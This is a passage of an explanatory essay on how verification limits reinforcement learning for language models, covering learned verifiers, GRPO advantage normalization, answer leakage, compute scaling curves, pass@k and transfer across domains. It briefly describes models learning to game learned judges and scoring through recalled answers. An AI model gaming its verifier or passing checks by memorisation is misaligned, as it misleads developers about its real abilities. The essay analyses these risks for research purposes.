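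*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which one model proposes ways to improve AI systems and a second model serves as the verifier by predicting how much each proposal would help. The predicted gain is the reward, so each check takes one call to a language model instead of a training run.

The predictions also supply new practice material. The process starts with a small number of real results and periodically adds new proposals, recording their predicted gains as if they were results. This saves a lot of compute, but the predictor's errors can carry over into later rounds. The proposer may also learn to make proposals that the predictor overrates, as models did with judges of essays. Running a random sample of the proposals would be one way to check for this.

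### Forecasts and the problem of leaked answers

Forecasts of world events have a reliable check in one sense, because the event either happens or it doesn't. But the outcome gives little information about the quality of a forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two attempts to forecast it give 70% and 90%. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

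| Outcome | Penalty for saying 70% | Penalty for saying 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% chance) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Event doesn't happen (30% chance) | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The 70% forecast scores better on average, but the overconfident one scores better on 70% of individual questions. The average difference reaches twice its standard error after around 80 such questions.

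GRPO can make this worse. If these two attempts form a group, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better score an advantage of +1 and the worse score −1, whatever the size of the difference. The overconfident forecast then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training would favour it. Without that division, the correct forecast would have the higher average advantage.

A developer can avoid waiting for results by using questions about past experiments, but the model may already know the answers. Suppose each question on a test asks which of two experiments succeeded, and the model has read the answers to 30% of the questions. If it recalls those and guesses the rest, it will score about 65% without any ability to predict. Training on the same questions would reward recall, as would training on a coding task whose fix the model remembers from the project's history.

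Carefully separating the training and test data solves only part of this problem. Narayanan and colleagues kept most groups of molecules that appeared together in multiple-choice questions entirely in either the training set or the test set. This kept test molecules out of related questions in ether0's training set, but it couldn't remove anything from the base model's pre-training data.

The most reliable protection is to use results that became known only after the model's pre-training data was collected. These results appear only as fast as laboratories and real-world events produce them, and a newer base model may have been trained on all of them.

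## Measured returns to compute, within and across domains

If easy checking lets a developer turn compute into ability, then more training compute should measurably improve ability on tasks that are easy to check. The same increase in compute should bring a smaller improvement on tasks where checking is slow or open to dispute. Researchers have tested the first prediction much more thoroughly than the second.

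### A curve for mathematics problems

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor) to measure how performance grows during RLVR. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, and rule-based checkers scored the answers. Every 100 training steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems from the same collection that they had kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

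$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. The model has made half of its possible gain when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the earliest 1,500, gave a ceiling of 64.5% and a $B$ of 1.70. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and stayed close to the prediction.

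With a $B$ of 1.70, doubling the compute from $C_{\text{mid}}$ takes the model from 50% of its possible gain to 76%. A second doubling takes it to 91% and a third to 97%. The third doubling uses as much compute as all the earlier training, but adds only about 6% of the possible gain.

The estimated ceiling depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, fitted the same data but predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. When Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted 74%, while the S-shaped curve still predicted 64.5%. The longer run favours the S-shaped curve, because its pass rate levelled off near 65%.

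Even with a check that took little compute, more compute therefore didn't bring unlimited improvement. Errors by the checker probably explain only a small part of the ceiling. Other researchers measured the recall of rule-based checkers in mathematics, and at that recall a model that solved every problem would still score at least 86%. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model, accuracy on a single practice task can approach 100% if the verifier is perfect, and about 3.2 times as much training eventually cuts the error rate tenfold. But their model assumes that the generator already solves the task occasionally. The measured ceiling probably reflects problems that the generator never solves in training and limits on how well it can apply what it learns to new problems.

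Several changes raised the ceiling without improving the verifier. In an early version of the method, using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, as did larger batches. A much larger model, Llama-4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO, a step some researchers dispute, made little difference.

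Khatri and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics and programming together. The pass rate in each subject followed a separate curve of the same form, and early results again predicted later ones. But all these curves describe pass rates on held-out problems of the kind the model trained on. In some runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising.

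### Straight lines, ceilings and games

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. A short run therefore may not show whether a model is near its ceiling.

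Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same straight-line growth on training tasks for a commercial model, and rising accuracy on tasks it was not trained on. These are Meta's claims about its own product. The growth could also still level off, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight.

Computer games offer a cleaner test, since the program that runs a game can score any number of attempts and restart the game exactly. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks from scratch on two single-player games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score didn't rise smoothly enough to predict the results of larger runs, so the researchers turned the results into simulated matches. Two trained networks played the same set of levels, the one with the higher score won each level, and the win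 rates were used to give every network an Elo rating, as in chess.

Each tenfold increase in compute raised the best rating by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. In both games, a network trained with ten times the compute of another should therefore beat it on about 80% of levels. Small runs predicted the ratings of runs with up to 100 times the compute. To use ten times the compute well, a developer would make the network about 2.7 times as large, measured by compute per frame, and have it play about 3.7 times as many frames.

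Even in these games, progress was not always regular. In Craftax, the best network size fell over part of the range as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues link this to interference between the skills the game requires, and argue that a scaling law may not exist for every environment. Perfect scoring and unlimited replays make steady returns possible, but how steady they are also depends on the game.

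### New abilities or better odds

A rising pass rate could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a single problem with pass rate $p$, the expected value is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

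When $k$ is large, a small pass rate counts almost as much as a high one. In this invented example, training greatly improves a model on one problem but leaves it unable to solve another.

| Model | Pass rate, problem 1 | Pass rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher before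 RLVR than after it when given 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it fundamentally new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions could enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

When $k$ is large, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To test whether luck explained the rare successes, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. On a set of school word problems, the untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they examined, and the trained model to 23. On AIME, the figures were five of six clear cases for the untrained model and four of six for the trained one. Luck therefore doesn't seem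 to explain most of these successes, although the AIME sample is tiny.

According to Khatri and colleagues, *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. Cheng and colleagues say such gains appear mostly on tasks that the original model rarely solves.

Their own experiments produced both results. Training on mathematics most often raised a model's pass@1 but lowered its pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task not included in the training, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. Google's Gemma 3 also solved more BoxNet problems within 1,024 attempts, although its pass@1 fell. Meta cites rising pass@16 as a sign that reinforcement learning preserved the variety of Muse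 Spark's reasoning. This is weak evidence against the findings of Yue and colleagues, in whose experiments the original models often overtook the trained ones only at larger $k$.

Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to identify the strategies in 16 responses to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range. Binary search may not have been new to the model, since a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

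Rad and colleagues' equations show that, in theory, RLVR can't reinforce a solution the model never produces. But language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts a researcher makes. That distinction may matter less to a developer. At the prices in the earlier example, raising a pass rate from 0.1% to 50% would cut the cost of a correct example from $21.00 to $0.04, even though the model could already solve the task.

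Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend what a model could solve. They gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and ran ordinary GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty. They repeated this three times for each of five models. Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR.

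A few teacher solutions were enough, and they supplied information that the checker couldn't. This fits the view that ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce correct solutions it can already find. It also suggests that a small amount of help can give RLVR new solutions to reinforce.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Some of the gains from RLVR may not come from the verifier. In the experiment mentioned earlier, random rewards raised a Qwen2.5-Math model's score by 21.4 points, even though they have a Youden's index of zero and the equation of Rad and colleagues therefore predicts no systematic gain from them.

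One possible explanation is clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a single update can change a token's probability. If clipping affects common and rare tokens differently, training could strengthen the model's existing tendencies even when the rewards are random. Clipping does seem to matter when rewards are unreliable, since restoring it raised a model's score by about 6 points in a separate study of noisy rewards that Gupta and Joshi review.

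Another explanation is that the model had seen some of the test problems during pre-training, as its ability to complete MATH-500 questions suggests. Training that made its answers more consistent might then have helped it recall their solutions. Both explanations could be partly right. Testing the model on problems written after its pre-training would help separate them, because gains from recall should disappear.

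The Qwen models also train unusually well on unreliable rewards. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached with correct rewards. Some of this rise may come from learning the expected answer format, since the starting score is very low. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, although Youden's index was still 0.4.

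A developer who relied on the Qwen result would greatly overestimate how many errors Llama could tolerate. A large gain in a Qwen model's mathematics score is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier, unless a comparison run with random rewards produces a much smaller gain. The studies by Yue, Cheng and Cai and their colleagues each included at least one other model family, so their findings don't rest on Qwen alone.

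### What carries over from mathematics and code

Cheng and colleagues tested whether practice on easily checked tasks improves a model's other abilities, which would make the lack of easy checks elsewhere matter much less. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks in other subjects one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help with everything else.

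Fine-tuning on written solutions usually did more harm outside mathematics than reinforcement learning did. Gemma got worse on every other subject tested after fine-tuning on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model. Qwen3-14B-Base also got worse on many tasks but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, perhaps because the solutions were more like its own output than like Gemma's. Huan and colleagues had also found in earlier experiments that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over more widely than fine-tuning.

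Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model in which a generator first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Let $S$ be the strategies that worked most often on the training tasks most similar to a new task, and let $M$ be the strategies that work on the new task. After enough training, the probability of choosing a strategy that works is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

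where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training. Suppose a model would originally use algebra on 30% of attempts at a new task, a systematic search on 10%, and other strategies on the remaining 60%. If mathematics training favours algebra and search equally, the model eventually uses algebra 75% of the time and search 25%. This helps if the new task requires a search, because the chance of choosing one rises from 10% to 25%. If the task requires any of the other strategies, the chance falls to zero.

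The formula describes an extreme case, and real training changes a model less. But it accounts for both improvement and forgetting without assuming that the model learns any new strategies. It also implies that transfer depends on whether two tasks reward the same strategies, not on how easily the second task can be checked. Mathematics practice might therefore help a model analyse a contract but not write a moving letter. Transfer is difficult to measure because an experiment needs a reliable score for the new task too.

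Errors in a verifier can also damage other abilities. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small Llama model with a noisy answer checker. When they didn't correct for the noise, the model's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

Chetan Rane, who manages reinforcement learning environments at Scale AI, told Kantrowitz that some generalization happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". Dwarkesh Patel questions whether practice on short tasks prepares a model for long ones. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model may perform worse on texts much longer than those it trained on, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

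The mixed results give some support to Toby Ord's guess that reinforcement learning will improve models greatly on the tasks they are trained on and little elsewhere. But Qwen improved on BoxNet after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, which shows that gains can sometimes spread to quite different tasks.

### Comparing domains

A percentage point on a mathematics test doesn't measure the same thing as a percentage point on a test of medical advice, so comparing scores directly is a poor way to tell which field improves faster. It might be better to compare how long training continues to help. Khatri and colleagues trained a mathematics model whose pass rate was still rising slightly after about 7,400 steps. In the medical rubric experiments described earlier, stronger graders' scores for models trained with a weak judge peaked after roughly 200 to 240 steps and then fell.

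One would expect this pattern if unreliable checks limit the gains from compute. But the studies used different models and batch sizes, and only the medical studies used a stricter grader for testing than for training. The difference in graders probably doesn't explain the whole result, because rule-based mathematics checkers accept few wrong answers and the mathematics model also improved on AIME. The reliability of the judge seems to matter more than the subject, since in one medical experiment a model trained with a stronger judge kept improving until training ended.

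Progress by commercial models is harder to compare across domains. The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, though faulty tests make the exact size of the gain uncertain. No similarly trusted score exists for essays or business advice. Popular benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, as Wei acknowledged.

Pre-training is another possible cause of the differences between fields. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower prediction error after pre-training had higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning. The correlations were between −0.93 and −0.99, and they strengthened with more reinforcement learning. They compare models rather than subjects, but they suggest that programming may improve quickly partly because so much code is publicly available, as well as because tests take little compute to run.

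Developers also invest more in some fields than in others. Rane told Kantrowitz that models are becoming less alike because some laboratories concentrate on programming while others focus on businesses or consumers. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data for health questions, where answers are hard to check. It also acknowledged that Muse Spark had gaps in programming, where work is often easy to check. A particular model can therefore do poorly in a field where checking is easy, and investment can partly make up for the difficulty of checking in other fields.

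But investment and cheap checking aren't entirely separate explanations for progress. A developer can expect a better return from buying practice tasks when their checks are cheap and reliable, so cheap checks may increase progress by attracting money. Controlling for investment would then also remove part of their effect.

### Computer use

Patel's main example of slow progress, operating websites and applications, is an awkward case for the verification argument because a program can often check whether an order went through or a form reached the right office. Besides the difficulty of repeating attempts, Patel mentions that pre-training includes relatively little high-quality visual material and that video fills a model's context window much faster than text.

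If repetition is the main problem, the cost formula for correct examples still applies, but the attempt is the expensive part. A copy of a website would lower that cost. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated $20,000 for a copy, which would add about 63 cents per attempt if the copy served 100 tasks with 320 attempts each. A $300,000 copy of a product like Slack would add about $9.40. Using each copy for more tasks could reduce both figures, although each task would also need its own check.

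Copies would also help test Patel's explanation. If models that practise on faithful copies improve about as quickly as they do at programming, the difficulty of repeating attempts was probably the main obstacle. If they still improve slowly, the shortage of visual training data or the length of video input would be a more likely cause. A developer could separate those two causes by giving some models a text description of each page instead of an image.
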